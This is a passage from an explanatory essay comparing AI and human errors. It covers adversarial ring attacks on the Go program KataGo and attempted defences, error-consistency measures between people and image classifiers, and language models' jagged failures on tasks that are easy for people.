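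| KataGo's visits per move | Games won by the adversary | Games played |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

More search helps KataGo, but not enough to be a practical defence. Ten million visits take over an hour per move on a high-end home computer. The last figure is also rough, because it comes from only 50 games, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%.

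Training the ring adversary took about 14% as much computing as training KataGo. The same group later lowered its estimate to 10% because it revised the computing used to train KataGo upward. By either estimate, the adversary took far less computing than KataGo, but still a substantial amount.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at above 99%. The estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the adversary captured the ring, so anyone monitoring it would have had no useful warning. The adversary's estimates were less extreme and changed more slowly.

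### Beating KataGo and losing to amateurs

Wang and colleagues put the ring adversary on a public Go server for a month, and amateurs beat it. This produces a loop:

- The adversary beats KataGo.
- KataGo beats professionals.
- Professionals beat amateurs.
- Amateurs beat the adversary.

Results like these are *non-transitive*, as in rock-paper-scissors. The adversary beats KataGo and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary. Professionals could presumably beat the adversary too.

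No single score per player can describe these results. If the player with the higher score always won, the adversary would need a higher score than KataGo, KataGo a higher score than the professionals, the professionals a higher score than the amateurs, and the amateurs a higher score than the adversary. The adversary's score would then have to be higher than itself. The competitor framing produces a ranking by strength, which has to leave out at least one of these results.

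Wang and colleagues cite an earlier argument that real games such as Go become more transitive, with fewer loops of this kind, as players get stronger, so comparisons between very strong players are mostly reliable. That may well be true of players who are trying to play good Go, but the adversary was trying to beat one particular opponent.

### From one program to others

The ring adversary rarely beat programs it had not trained against. It won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, both superhuman. It is odd that it won any, since it loses to amateurs. It was also at a disadvantage, because its search used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves, and those predictions were often wrong.

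Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, was better than the adversary at adapting the attack. After studying the adversary's games, he played the ring attack without a computer's help and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot that someone else was running on a public server. He even won after giving the bot nine handicap stones, which are free stones placed at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would beat practically anyone. He also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each was using 100,000 visits per move.

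Other players have since used ring attacks against ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt, so the rates of 6.1% and 3.5% greatly understate how general the weakness is. Those rates measure how well one adversary program's play transfers to other Go programs, whereas a person who understands the idea can adjust it to a new opponent. The attack took a lot of computing to discover but almost none to use afterwards.

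### Three attempts at a defence

In December 2022, Wu began training KataGo on ring positions by starting about 0.08% of its self-play games with a ring attack under way. By May 2023 this seemed to have worked. With 32 visits, the newest network won all 50 of its games against the original adversary. Wang and colleagues then gave the adversary about 50% more training, against the improved networks, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

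In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three straightforward defences to see whether any would hold up against an adversary trained specifically to beat it. The table gives the best attacks they found, with the computing used to train each attack as a share of that used to train the program it beat.

| Defence | Attack | Program's visits | Attack's win rate | Attack's share of computing |
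|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Ring positions, to December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| Ring positions, to May 2024 | Ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, from the ninth round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
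| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, newly trained | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

Wu's own defence was to train KataGo on ring positions, and by December 2023 it had received more than twice as much of this training as in May 2023. The December network no longer lost to the original adversary, but it lost to a retrained one. It also had a second weakness, unrelated to rings. In the "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly let the adversary capture two stones, apparently to take one back. But Go forbids a player from repeating an earlier board position, and this rule blocked the recapture, so a dead group of the adversary's came back to life. The gift attack became much less effective when KataGo searched more. Wu added examples of both attacks to the training games in February 2024, but Tseng and colleagues beat the May 2024 network with a larger, more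 oblong ring.

Wu's method relied on positions that people had written by hand. Tseng and colleagues automated the process. Over nine rounds, they trained KataGo against an adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself. It learned to beat every adversary it had trained against, though it rarely won every game, even against opponents that played terribly. The adversary from the last round still beat it. A new adversary that had not been part of the earlier rounds also beat it when KataGo searched little. The new adversary won only 4% of games when KataGo's search was increased to 4,096 visits, so the defence did make KataGo harder to beat.

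The defense also made KataGo worse at ordinary Go. The original KataGo won 66% of its games against the defended program when both used 4,096 visits. At the same setting, however, the original lost 97% of its games to the best attack found against it, while the defended program lost 59%. Someone who chose between the two by holding a match would therefore have picked the program that was easier to exploit.

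KataGo and the other programs that lost to ring attacks probably all used *convolutional* networks, though some of the programs are not public. These networks combine information from neighbouring points and pass it across the board layer by layer. A *vision transformer* can relate distant parts of an image, or a Go board, directly. Tseng and colleagues trained a vision transformer to play Go from scratch. It won two of three games against professionals, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, rates it as just short of superhuman at 32,768 visits. A ring attack beat it in 78% of games even when it used twice as many visits.

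The 467% figure for this attack makes it look as though it took far more computing than the program it beat, because most of that computing went into training the original adversary, which the researchers reused. Retraining the adversary for the new target took less computing than training the target itself, which had only a brief training run.

### A standard based on what a person would have done

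Every imperfect Go program will lose to some opponent, and losing to a stronger one is not a flaw in itself. To distinguish such losses from the kind described here, Tseng and colleagues propose that a program should not make a game-losing blunder that a human would avoid. They call a system that meets this standard *human-robust*. Its worst-case performance is better than a person's average performance.

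A system is human-robust in a given setting if there is no point at which an ordinarily skilled person could take over some of its decisions and consistently and intentionally get a much better result. In the ring example, KataGo, playing White, can still win the race when the ring is down to three liberties. If KataGo is about to play elsewhere, an amateur could take over for three moves, capture the stones inside and hand the game back. KataGo would then win, so it is not human-robust in this setting.

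Each part of the definition excludes something:

- An imaginary observer who knows everything decides when the person takes over. Otherwise the person would have to predict KataGo's blunders or outplay it for the whole game.
- The person has no hindsight, so they can't use what they learned from watching the blunder happen.
- The person must get the better result on purpose. Some beginners waste moves capturing stones that are already doomed. This habit would happen to protect them from some attacks, but it would disappear as they improved.
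- The setting includes a stated range of opponents. If the opponent is simply a better Go program, an amateur who took over would do no good, and so the loss doesn't count against the system.

None of the programs tested came close to the standard. According to Tseng and colleagues, an amateur could defend against these attacks almost every time by capturing the inner stones or not offering the gift.

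The human-robust standard also compares the program with humans, but it tests whether any single decision was worse than an ordinary person's. A match adds up all the decisions in a game, so KataGo's thousands of superior moves outweigh one terrible one. The standard's practical weakness is that no all-knowing observer exists, so someone has to find the positions in which the program blunders. A program may pass only because the searchers were poor. Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure how much computing it takes to train a successful attack, and how quickly extra search by the program reduces the damage.

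### Why programs misjudge rings

Wu's explanation begins with how Go players judge whether a group is safe. An *eye* is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two eyes is safe because the opponent cannot fill both at once. An eye is false if the opponent can cut off part of the group around it. As a rule of thumb, this is possible when the opponent controls at least two of the four points diagonally next to the eye. The rule works for ordinary groups but fails for a ring, where stones that look cut off at the eye are still connected around the other side.

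Wu says people also get this wrong at first but usually understand it quickly once someone explains it. The network had encountered very few rings, so it evaluated them using patterns that work for ordinary groups. Wang and colleagues found evidence of this inside the network by comparing ring positions with near-identical ones in which a single changed stone broke the ring. The network processed the two almost identically until its 26th layer, where a few components behaved very differently. Training on ring positions changed those components.

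A lack of examples is only part of the explanation, because the defended networks had seen many rings and still lost to new ones. To a person, the rings in the nine rounds of attack and defence were minor variations on one idea and about equally easy to handle, but learning to defend one did not reliably help the network with the next. Wu points out that there are many variations, because groups can differ in their number of liberties, the size of their eyes and how many other groups are in the race.

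Convolution is unlikely to be the main cause of the weakness, because the vision transformer had the same weakness without it. Convolution had seemed a plausible cause because information has to travel through many layers to get around a large ring, and Wu had suggested that convolutional networks learn a local method of judging groups that fails on big ones. But the transformer misjudged rings even on an 11-by-11 board, where no two points are very far apart. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would do better. They mention another team's network, part convolutional and part transformer, that was more robust to ring positions but still vulnerable.

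They consider self-play the most likely remaining cause. All the programs known to be vulnerable seem to have learned this way, and a program that only plays against itself is unlikely to explore unusual positions. If neither side recognises that a ring is in danger, neither will try to exploit it, so the mistake goes uncorrected. But the nine-round defence mixed self-play with games against an opponent that did exploit the mistake, and the program still did not learn to recognise the danger in general. This suggests a broader problem with how neural networks generalise. Separating the two explanations would require training a similar network without self-play, for instance against a large and varied population of opponents, and then attacking it. No one seems to have done this with a top Go program.

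### KataGo in 2026

The latest KataGo network in the published attacks dates from May 2024, and KataGo has changed since then. In the March 2026 *Go Magic* interview, Wu says that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the ring positions it used to get wrong. But he calls the underlying problem "still unsolved", because nobody knows how to make a network reliable on every such position, and some unusual combination will still defeat it.

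A few months later KataGo switched to transformer-based networks. AI Sensei, a company that sells Go analysis, says in *transformers are here better analysis for everyone* (2026) that the new networks are significantly stronger and misread fewer complicated fights. The experiment with the vision transformer suggests that the new design won't remove the weakness by itself. But that program had no training on ring positions and was much weaker than today's KataGo. No one seems to have published an attack on the new networks, so we don't know how exploitable they are.

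In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked player, beat the Go program KataGo by two games to one. He received a two-stone handicap, which the Guangzhou newspaper 羊城晚报, in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), values at about 17 points. Shin had five hours per game, plus 30 seconds a move once that ran out. KataGo had 20 seconds a move and had to stop computing while Shin was thinking. The result is evidence of how large a head start the best human needs at those settings. The same result would mean something different at other settings, so a report of a match needs to state how much search the program was allowed.

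The match did not test the weakness to rings, because Shin did not try to make one. The game designer Frank Lantz, in *go lives* (2026), asked the Go teacher Nate Morse whether the weakness had played any part. Morse said it hadn't. He added that the most obvious versions were "sort of patched" and that it "would have been lame" for Shin to try. He expects that there are many other weaknesses that are harder for people to understand.

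Morse also finds such attacks uninteresting, because developers can train KataGo on whatever beats it and the attack then stops working. Both research teams found that this is true of any single attack, but between 2022 and 2024 a new attack beat each new defence, usually one that took little computing to find. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to defend against them, so a defender who has to find every attack in advance needs a lot of computing. Effective ring attacks may have run out since 2024, but nobody has shown this.

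### Why contests did not find the weakness

After KataGo came out in 2019, enthusiasts and professionals constantly played against it and used it to review their games, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited either weakness before they did. Most people who play KataGo are trying to play good Go, so they have no reason to make the moves that set up a ring attack, which are bad against almost anyone else. Morse's remark about Shin shows that manners can also discourage players from exploiting a weakness, because a match is supposed to show who plays better and winning by a known trick spoils it.

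The KataGo case supports the second step of the argument against the competitor framing, that comparisons report averages. A win rate of nearly 100% against strong human players was accurate, but it did not show that KataGo played worse than a beginner in one type of position. The case also fits the first step, that human tests sample what is hard for humans. Strong players test a program with subtle positions, not with obvious ones such as a ring that can be saved by capturing the stones inside it.

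The case is weaker evidence that comparison with *humans* is to blame. Wu had already tested several Go programs and found that they misjudged rings, but nobody seems to have used this to win games. KataGo had also played other programs and vast numbers of games against itself, and those games did not reveal how easily an opponent could beat it. A tournament between programs would probably have missed the ring attack too. An opponent whose only aim was to make KataGo lose found the attack. The case also leaves the third step untested, because no one measured, before the attack became known, what Go players expected KataGo to do in such positions.

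How much the weakness matters depends on whether an opponent is trying to exploit it. Rings are rare in ordinary games, so a student who uses KataGo to review her games will seldom get bad advice because of them. Someone who bets money on KataGo against a stranger may lose every time, because the stranger can create rings on purpose. KataGo's average strength is therefore a reasonable guide for the student but useless to the gambler.

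### How far the result extends beyond Go

At about the same time as Wang and colleagues, another team trained an adversary against a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo. The adversary won 90% of games when the program used no search and 65% when the program used 800 visits. Evidence that Go programs are vulnerable to trained opponents therefore comes from more than one team and more than one program, but all of it comes from the same game and the same family of training methods.

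Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. Tseng and colleagues argue the opposite, that Go should be an easy case for robustness because the programs are far better than people, an attacker can only make legal moves, and the training already consists of playing against an opponent. They reason that if robustness is hard to achieve even in Go, it will be harder in open-ended work. This argument about difficulty is plausible, but it can't be used to estimate how often any other system fails. A language model learns mainly from text rather than from self-play, so if self-play causes the ring problem, a language model's weaknesses will have other causes.

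The result may not hold even for all games. Some poker programs that beat top professionals use a method called *counterfactual regret minimisation*, which aims directly at a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Researchers have also extended related methods to Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces and far more possible games than Go. Wang and colleagues list these methods as promising alternatives for Go but did not test them.

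## Comparing which images people and models get wrong

Researchers needed a specially trained opponent to find KataGo's weakness to rings. Image recognition allows a more direct check, because a person and a program can label the same pictures and researchers can compare their mistakes image by image. In the 2014 ImageNet study, GoogLeNet and the main human annotator shared 30 errors. Whether that is a lot depends on how many errors they would share by chance if their mistakes were unrelated.

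### Measuring shared errors

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann introduced *error consistency* in *Beyond accuracy* (2020). It measures how much two systems agree on which cases they get right and wrong, beyond the agreement their accuracies predict by chance. They adapted it from Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic social scientists use to check how well two people's ratings agree.

The first step is to note, for each image, only whether each system was right or wrong. The *observed agreement* is the share of images that both got right or both got wrong. If the systems have accuracies *a* and *b* and their errors are unrelated, both are right with probability *ab* and both are wrong with probability (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*). The *expected agreement* is the sum of the two:

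*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Error consistency is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is its maximum possible value. κ is 1 if the two systems fail on exactly the same images, 0 if their errors overlap as much as chance predicts, and negative if they overlap less.

If two observers each label 900 of 1,000 images correctly, by chance they would both be right or both be wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of the images. If they both get the same 40 images wrong, each gets another 60 wrong alone, so they differ on 120 images and agree on the other 88%. κ is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / 0.18, or about 0.33.

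| Errors they share | Images on which they disagree | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 1 |
| 40 | 120 | 88% | 0.33 |
| 10 | 180 | 82% | 0 |
| 0 | 200 | 80% | −0.11 |

Both observers score 90% in every row, so they must agree on at least 80% of the images. Raw agreement between two accurate systems therefore means little.

Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025) prove in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that, when two observers are equally accurate, κ equals the share of images on which one would have to copy the other's result if the rest of their results were unrelated. With κ at one third, the second observer copies 333 results, about 33 of them errors. On the other 667 images, the two share about 7 errors by chance, which brings the total to the 40 in the table.

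The interpretation fails when accuracies differ, because the difference limits how high κ can go. Suppose a model gets 95% of images right and a person gets 75%. Even if the person misses every image that the model misses, κ is only 0.27. If the model were perfect, κ would be 0 whatever the person did. A low κ between people and a much better model is therefore weak evidence that the model makes strange mistakes.

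The counts from 2014 give a κ of about 0.30 for GoogLeNet and the main annotator, and a little over 0.2 for the two human annotators, who shared only five errors. On ordinary photographs, the network's errors seem to have resembled a person's about as much as another person's did. But the counts are too small to support a firm conclusion. If the two people had shared three errors instead of five, their κ would have been only about 0.1.

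### Comparing the wrong answers

Error consistency counts two systems as agreeing when both are wrong, even if one calls a bear a cat and the other calls it a book. *Measuring Error Alignment for Decision-Making Systems* (Xu, Bikakis and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes *misclassification agreement*, which measures how often two systems give the same wrong label. It applies the error consistency formula to the labels, using only the images that both systems got wrong.

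Suppose the two observers with 40 shared errors were choosing from 16 categories, and each spread its wrong answers evenly over them. They would give the same wrong label by chance 6.25% of the time. If they gave the same wrong label on 25 of the 40 images, or 62.5%, their misclassification agreement would be (0.625 − 0.0625) / (1 − 0.0625) = 0.6.

Xu and colleagues compare this to a multiple-choice exam. Two students who keep choosing the same wrong options may share a misunderstanding, or the questions may be ambiguous. Similarly, two systems may both call a blurred bear a dog because the blur makes it look like one.

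Misclassification agreement leaves out images that only one system got wrong, so two systems could fail on almost entirely different images and still score 1 if they gave the same labels to the few they both missed. Xu and colleagues compared many pairs of people and models and found some with high error consistency but low misclassification agreement, mostly on badly distorted images where both did poorly. They found low error consistency with high misclassification agreement mostly where both were accurate.

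Both measures become unreliable when errors are rare. Two observers with 90% accuracy whose errors are independent would both misclassify about 10 of 1,000 images, so their misclassification agreement would depend on about 10 images. At 99% accuracy, they would both misclassify about one image in 10,000.

Neither measure shows whether a model's mistakes are of an unfamiliar kind. A model could confuse breeds of terrier, as people do, but on different photographs. Its error consistency with people could then be zero, even though people make the same kind of mistake.

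### Texture and shape

Some early evidence that networks and people recognise objects differently came from pictures with two plausible answers. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) combined the shape of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They built 1,280 such images from ordinary pictures that four well-known convolutional networks had all labelled correctly. People nearly always labelled the ordinary pictures correctly too. The researchers asked people to click on whatever they saw in the mixed images and told them there was no right answer.

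Most people labelled the picture with a cat's shape and an elephant's texture a cat, while most of the networks labelled it an elephant. When answers named either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, compared with 22.1% for the network ResNet-50 and 31.2% for GoogLeNet.

An ordinary test doesn't separate recognition by shape from recognition by texture, because cat shapes normally come with cat fur. Networks restricted to patches of nine by nine pixels, too small to show an object's shape, had the right label among their top five guesses for 70% of ImageNet images. A network could therefore do well on the benchmark without learning much about shape.

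The preference for texture was a real difference from people, but it depended on the training pictures. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet's photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer identified the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these pictures chose shape over texture 81% of the time.

### Networks that resembled one another

For their 2020 study, Geirhos and colleagues reused ten people's answers to the mixed images, to 160 line drawings and to 160 silhouettes. Each person had seen each image for a fraction of a second and then chosen one of 16 categories, such as "dog" or "chair". The researchers tested sixteen standard convolutional networks on the same images, along with CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system.

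On the mixed images, error consistency averaged 0.331 between two people but only 0.068 between ResNet-50 and a person. CORnet-S scored 0.066 with people, and AlexNet, a much older and less accurate network, scored 0.080. Yet CORnet-S and ResNet-50 had an error consistency of 0.711 with each other. In all three experiments, the networks' errors resembled one another more than people's errors did. The two networks with the most similar errors on the line drawings, at 0.793, came from different families and had 121 and 18 layers.

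Networks with better ImageNet scores made errors that were more human-like on the silhouettes, but not on the mixed images or the line drawings. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, their errors tended to be less human-like.

The main objection is that people were more accurate than the networks. On the silhouettes, people averaged 75% and the networks 54%, which caps κ at about 0.56. Two people, or two networks, are usually closer in accuracy, so the cap mostly lowers the scores between people and networks. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025), which compares networks with monkeys, attributes the low scores at least partly to this mismatch. It applied the same measure to recordings of monkeys' brains and found an average κ of 0.13 between networks and brains, while the average between networks (0.23) was almost the same as between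 monkeys (0.22).

Misclassification agreement is useful here because it depends only on images that both systems missed, so a difference in accuracy doesn't cap it in the same way. Xu and colleagues found in 2024 that this agreement tended to be lower between a person and a model than between two people or two models on pictures restyled as paintings. Unequal accuracy is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap.

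### Larger models

Networks improved quickly after these experiments, mainly because developers trained them on far more pictures. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) compared 52 models with 90 people on 17 sets of altered images, including sketches, blurred pictures and pictures with random noise. The people gave 85,120 answers in total. For 12 of the sets, the researchers collected new answers by showing several people the same images. An earlier experiment had shown each person different images, so it could not reveal whether people made the same errors.

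The best models were now at least as accurate as people on most of the sets. However, people saw each image for only a fifth of a second and, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge, might have done better with more time.

Models and people still made different errors overall. On the five sets where people were more accurate than the models (sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, blurred images and the mixtures of shape and texture), more accurate models made more human-like errors. This pattern did not appear on the other twelve sets, where models were more accurate than people. On the sketches, a few models agreed with people more than with standard networks. One was CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million images with accompanying text.

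Arithmetic may explain part of this split. The highest possible κ rises as a model's accuracy approaches that of people, and falls as the model becomes more accurate than they are. The same problem affects the comparison between CLIP and Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images. Noisy Student scored poorly on error consistency, but it was also far more accurate than people, while CLIP's accuracy was close to theirs.

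Training data helps explain why networks resembled one another. Geirhos and colleagues found that two networks with different designs trained on the same pictures agreed much more than two networks with the same design trained on very different pictures. Networks trained on the same pictures can learn the same shortcuts, such as relying on texture, even if their designs differ.

### How precise the scores are

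None of the early studies reported how much a model's overall score might have changed with different images. Klein and colleagues estimated this by *bootstrapping*. They drew many random samples from the original images, allowing repeats within a sample, and recalculated κ for each. The range containing the middle 95% of the results is a confidence interval.

In their simulations, the interval was about 0.2 wide with 400 images, roughly as large as the gap between people and machines in the 2021 study. That study averaged over many sets of images, so its overall result was more secure. When Klein and colleagues bootstrapped the whole calculation, people still agreed with one another more than models agreed with people, but most differences between models were too small to distinguish from noise. On Brain-Score, a public ranking of how brain-like models are, any of the top ten could have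 been second in error consistency.

The re-analysis rules out chance as an explanation of the gap but doesn't remove the effect of unequal accuracy. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per system and an accuracy of about 75%, never above 90%. When comparing several models with people, they would ideally use images hard enough that people get half of them right. κ then equals the share of copied results even if the models differ in accuracy.

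Such images are hard to choose across different kinds of distortion, because a blur setting of 5 and a noise setting of 0.2 are not on the same scale, and some settings destroy so much of the picture that everybody is guessing.

### A scale of human difficulty

Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, ranked distortions by how much harder they make the images for people. For each distortion at each strength, they converted people's accuracy *p* into log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), which spreads out accuracies close to 100%. The difficulty score is then

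(mean log-odds with the distortion − mean log-odds without it) / standard deviation without it

Without distortion, the mean log-odds of people's accuracy was 2.14, or about 89% correct, and the standard deviation was 0.28. A distortion that cut everyone's accuracy to 50%, where the log-odds are 0, would score −2.14 / 0.28, or about −7.6. At certain levels, blur and a filter that keeps only fine detail can have similar scores even though the pictures look very different.

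Xu and colleagues applied the scale to 14 of the 17 image sets from 2021, using the original human answers. A statistical method for finding clusters sorted the distortions into four regimes:

- **Reference:** undistorted images and those with very mild distortions.
- **Near:** people make moderately more errors.
- **Far:** people do much worse, but still better than chance.
- **Extreme:** people do no better than chance.

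They left the extreme regime out when ranking the models, because similar guesses there reveal little about how anyone recognises objects. A distortion's difficulty on the scale also predicted the pattern of people's mistakes better than its type did.

The researchers compared 31 models with people, using the average of error consistency and misclassification agreement. They divided each model's agreement with people by the agreement between people on the same images, so a model that agreed with people as much as people agreed with one another would score 1.

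Vision-language models, which learn from images paired with text, were the most consistently human-like. They and the convolutional networks ranked above the vision transformers in the near regime, but the convolutional networks ranked below the other two in the far regime. The paper's introduction reverses the order of convolutional networks and transformers, but its results, abstract and discussion support the order given here.

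Pooling all the distortions would have hidden this reversal, which may be related to texture. Under mild distortion, an object's texture and shape usually still indicate the same object, so a network that relies on texture can make human-like errors for a different reason. Heavy distortion removes the fine detail, and the convolutional networks' agreement with people fell almost to zero on some image sets.

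Overall, no model agreed with people as closely as people agreed with each other, although several came close in misclassification agreement on some mild distortions. On those images, the same misleading features seem to have led people and models to the same wrong answer.

The vision-language models in this study were versions of CLIP and BLIP, which match pictures with text, rather than current chatbots that accept images. They were also trained on far more pictures than most of the other models. Xu and colleagues suggest that language may have made the models' confusions more human-like, but the larger training sets could also explain the result.

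### Newer models and new distortions

Models are now trained on so much of the web that they have already seen blurred and noisy pictures. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) therefore invented six distortions that are very unlikely to appear online. They showed the distorted images to 19 people, for 2.5 seconds per image, and to 58 vision models. They also tested GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024, on a sample of the images.

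| Distortion | Average person | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image rebuilt from tiny photographs | 50.8% | 42.8% | 34.9% |
| Image redrawn in short vertical lines | 43.6% | 45.4% | 37.0% |
| Strips and colours shifted sideways | 71.0% | 65.1% | 46.2% |
| Checkerboard of light and dark squares | 53.1% | 80.1% | 84.4% |
| Geometric shapes on top | 34.3% | 54.2% | 60.9% |
| Patches of other photographs on top | 29.1% | 36.5% | 38.1% |
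| **Average** | **47.0%** | **54.1%** | **50.2%** |

Gemini's average was only about three points above a typical person's, but it did 25 points worse than a typical person on images with shifted strips and 31 points better on the checkerboards. Its results differed from people's on nearly every kind of distortion, so the similar averages don't show that it saw these images much as people do.

The best specialised vision model averaged 67.5%. Li and colleagues think such models probably recognise some objects from the background still visible around them. At the highest strength, the patches covered about 92% of the object, yet some models could still name it. Using the background is sensible when the object is hidden, but it could mislead a model when an object appears somewhere unusual.

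Error consistency between the vision models and people ranged from about 0 to a little over 0.4. Li and colleagues say that this matches the range for older models on other images, and conclude that models have become more accurate without becoming more human-like. However, only one person saw each image, so there is no figure for agreement between people, which makes it hard to say whether 0.4 is low. It is higher than the 0.331 between people on the mixed images of 2020, though κ values from different sets of images aren't directly comparable.

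Studies of more recent models have mostly compared models with themselves or with each other. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on 300 images in which they had to follow a path and answer with a sequence of eight colours. Each model took the test three times. Error consistency between runs of the same model ranged from 0.64 to 0.96. When two runs both failed on an image, they gave exactly the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. There are too many possible sequences for this to be luck, so the models were making systematic mistakes, which a researcher can study and describe.

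*From Seeing to Reporting* (2026) found similarly persistent errors when models had to click on objects in an image. A second attempt by the same model repeated 64% to 83% of its errors. A different model shared only some of them, so it was better at catching mistakes. With both checks accepting the same share of answers, a different model caught 9 of GPT-6.1's 23 errors, while a second run of GPT-6.1 caught 6. These numbers are small, but current models seem less interchangeable than the convolutional networks of 2020 did.

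### Whether the gap is closing

Models have caught up with people in accuracy on many kinds of distorted image and are now ahead on several. There is less evidence that their remaining errors have become human-like. Models trained on more pictures did make errors more like people's on five of the image sets from 2021, and vision-language models came closest to people in the 2026 comparison. But that comparison reused the 2021 answers, and tests on new distortions in 2025 showed no clear progress.

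No one seems to have published an error-consistency comparison between people and the leading models of late 2026. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) reports that newer models make fewer mistakes recognising objects when describing a scene, although Gemini mistook a lamp for a second gun in one picture. This decline doesn't show whether the remaining mistakes are the kind people make.

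The question also becomes harder to answer as models improve. On easy images there are too few errors to compare, and on hard ones models may be so much more accurate than people that κ has to be low. A model that got every image right that people get wrong, and missed a few that people get right, would have a negative κ, though it would be more useful than a human-like model for most purposes. Its few errors would still matter to someone relying on a person to check its work, if that person skipped images that look easy.

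### What equal accuracy can show

If two systems are each right on 95% of images, we can at least conclude that one is right and the other wrong on no more than 10% of them. Someone who needs only a rough count of the cats in a large collection of ordinary photographs may not care which system they use.

Equal accuracy is not good evidence that two systems make the same errors. The two observers at 90% could share all 100 of their errors or none. Even two people with the same score often fail on different images, as the κ of 0.331 shows. We can guess a person's mistakes better than a model's because we know how people see, and the score adds little to that.

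Equal accuracy on one set of images also doesn't show that two systems will agree on another. People and the four networks of 2018 were almost equally good at recognising ordinary cats and elephants, but no one could have predicted from those scores how each would classify a cat with an elephant's skin.

These results support part of the argument against the competitor framing. In its third step, readers of an image benchmark assume that a model with a human score has a human error profile. Readers who assume this will often be wrong, but the experiments can't show how many do, because they measured errors and not readers' expectations.

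## Tasks that are easy for people and hard for language models

A language model, unlike an image classifier, does thousands of tasks, from proving theorems to counting the mugs in a photograph, so it can be far better than people at one and worse at another. *Jaggedness* means being strong at tasks people find hard and weak at tasks people find easy. Melanie Mitchell writes in The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* that a person's skill at one kind of problem often predicts their skill at similar ones, while an AI's does not.

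Writers describe at least three patterns in language models' failures. First, the order of difficulty can differ from the human one, so that a model solves a problem most people can't and fails one that most people get right. *From Isolated Tasks to Structured Capabilities* (Fang, Wo and colleagues, 2026) calls this "ability inversion". Second, a model may answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when asked again, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Third, rewording a question can change whether a model gets it right. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that fails at "Add 3913 and 92" but succeeds with "3913 + 92 =".

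A system can fail at tasks that people find easy and still be consistent. A pocket calculator can multiply seven-digit numbers but can't count the letters in "seven", and it gives the same product every time. A tired bookkeeper may get a sum right in the morning and wrong at night, but he finds the same sums hard as everyone else does. Asking a model the same question five times and taking the most common answer helps work around inconsistency, but not if the model gets the question wrong every time.

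### Answers that are likely as text

Language models learn mostly by predicting the next word of text from the internet, a method called autoregression. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) used this fact to predict that models would fail more often when the right answer is an unlikely piece of text, even on tasks where likelihood should make no difference.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding is mechanical, and the same steps work whether the message is an ordinary sentence or a jumble of words. GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when they were likely sentences and 13% when they were unlikely ones. When reversing lists of words, it got 97% right if the result was a likely sentence and 53% if it wasn't.

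GPT-4 also did better on more common versions of a task. A cipher that shifts letters by 13 places is over 100 times as common in internet text as one that shifts them by 12. In one example, GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13. Given the same sentence with a shift of 12, it answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." It could also multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but it got the wrong result when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

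Bayes' rule shows how a decoder could produce a fluent sentence that doesn't match the cipher:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

The first factor on the right measures how well a message fits the letters on the page, and the second measures how common the message is as text. For a perfect decoder, the first factor is zero for every wrong message, so the second doesn't matter. But for a model that handles the cipher imperfectly, the first factor might be only 20 times as large for the right message as for a familiar wrong one. If the wrong message is 100 times as common, the model will rate it 5 times as probable as the right one.

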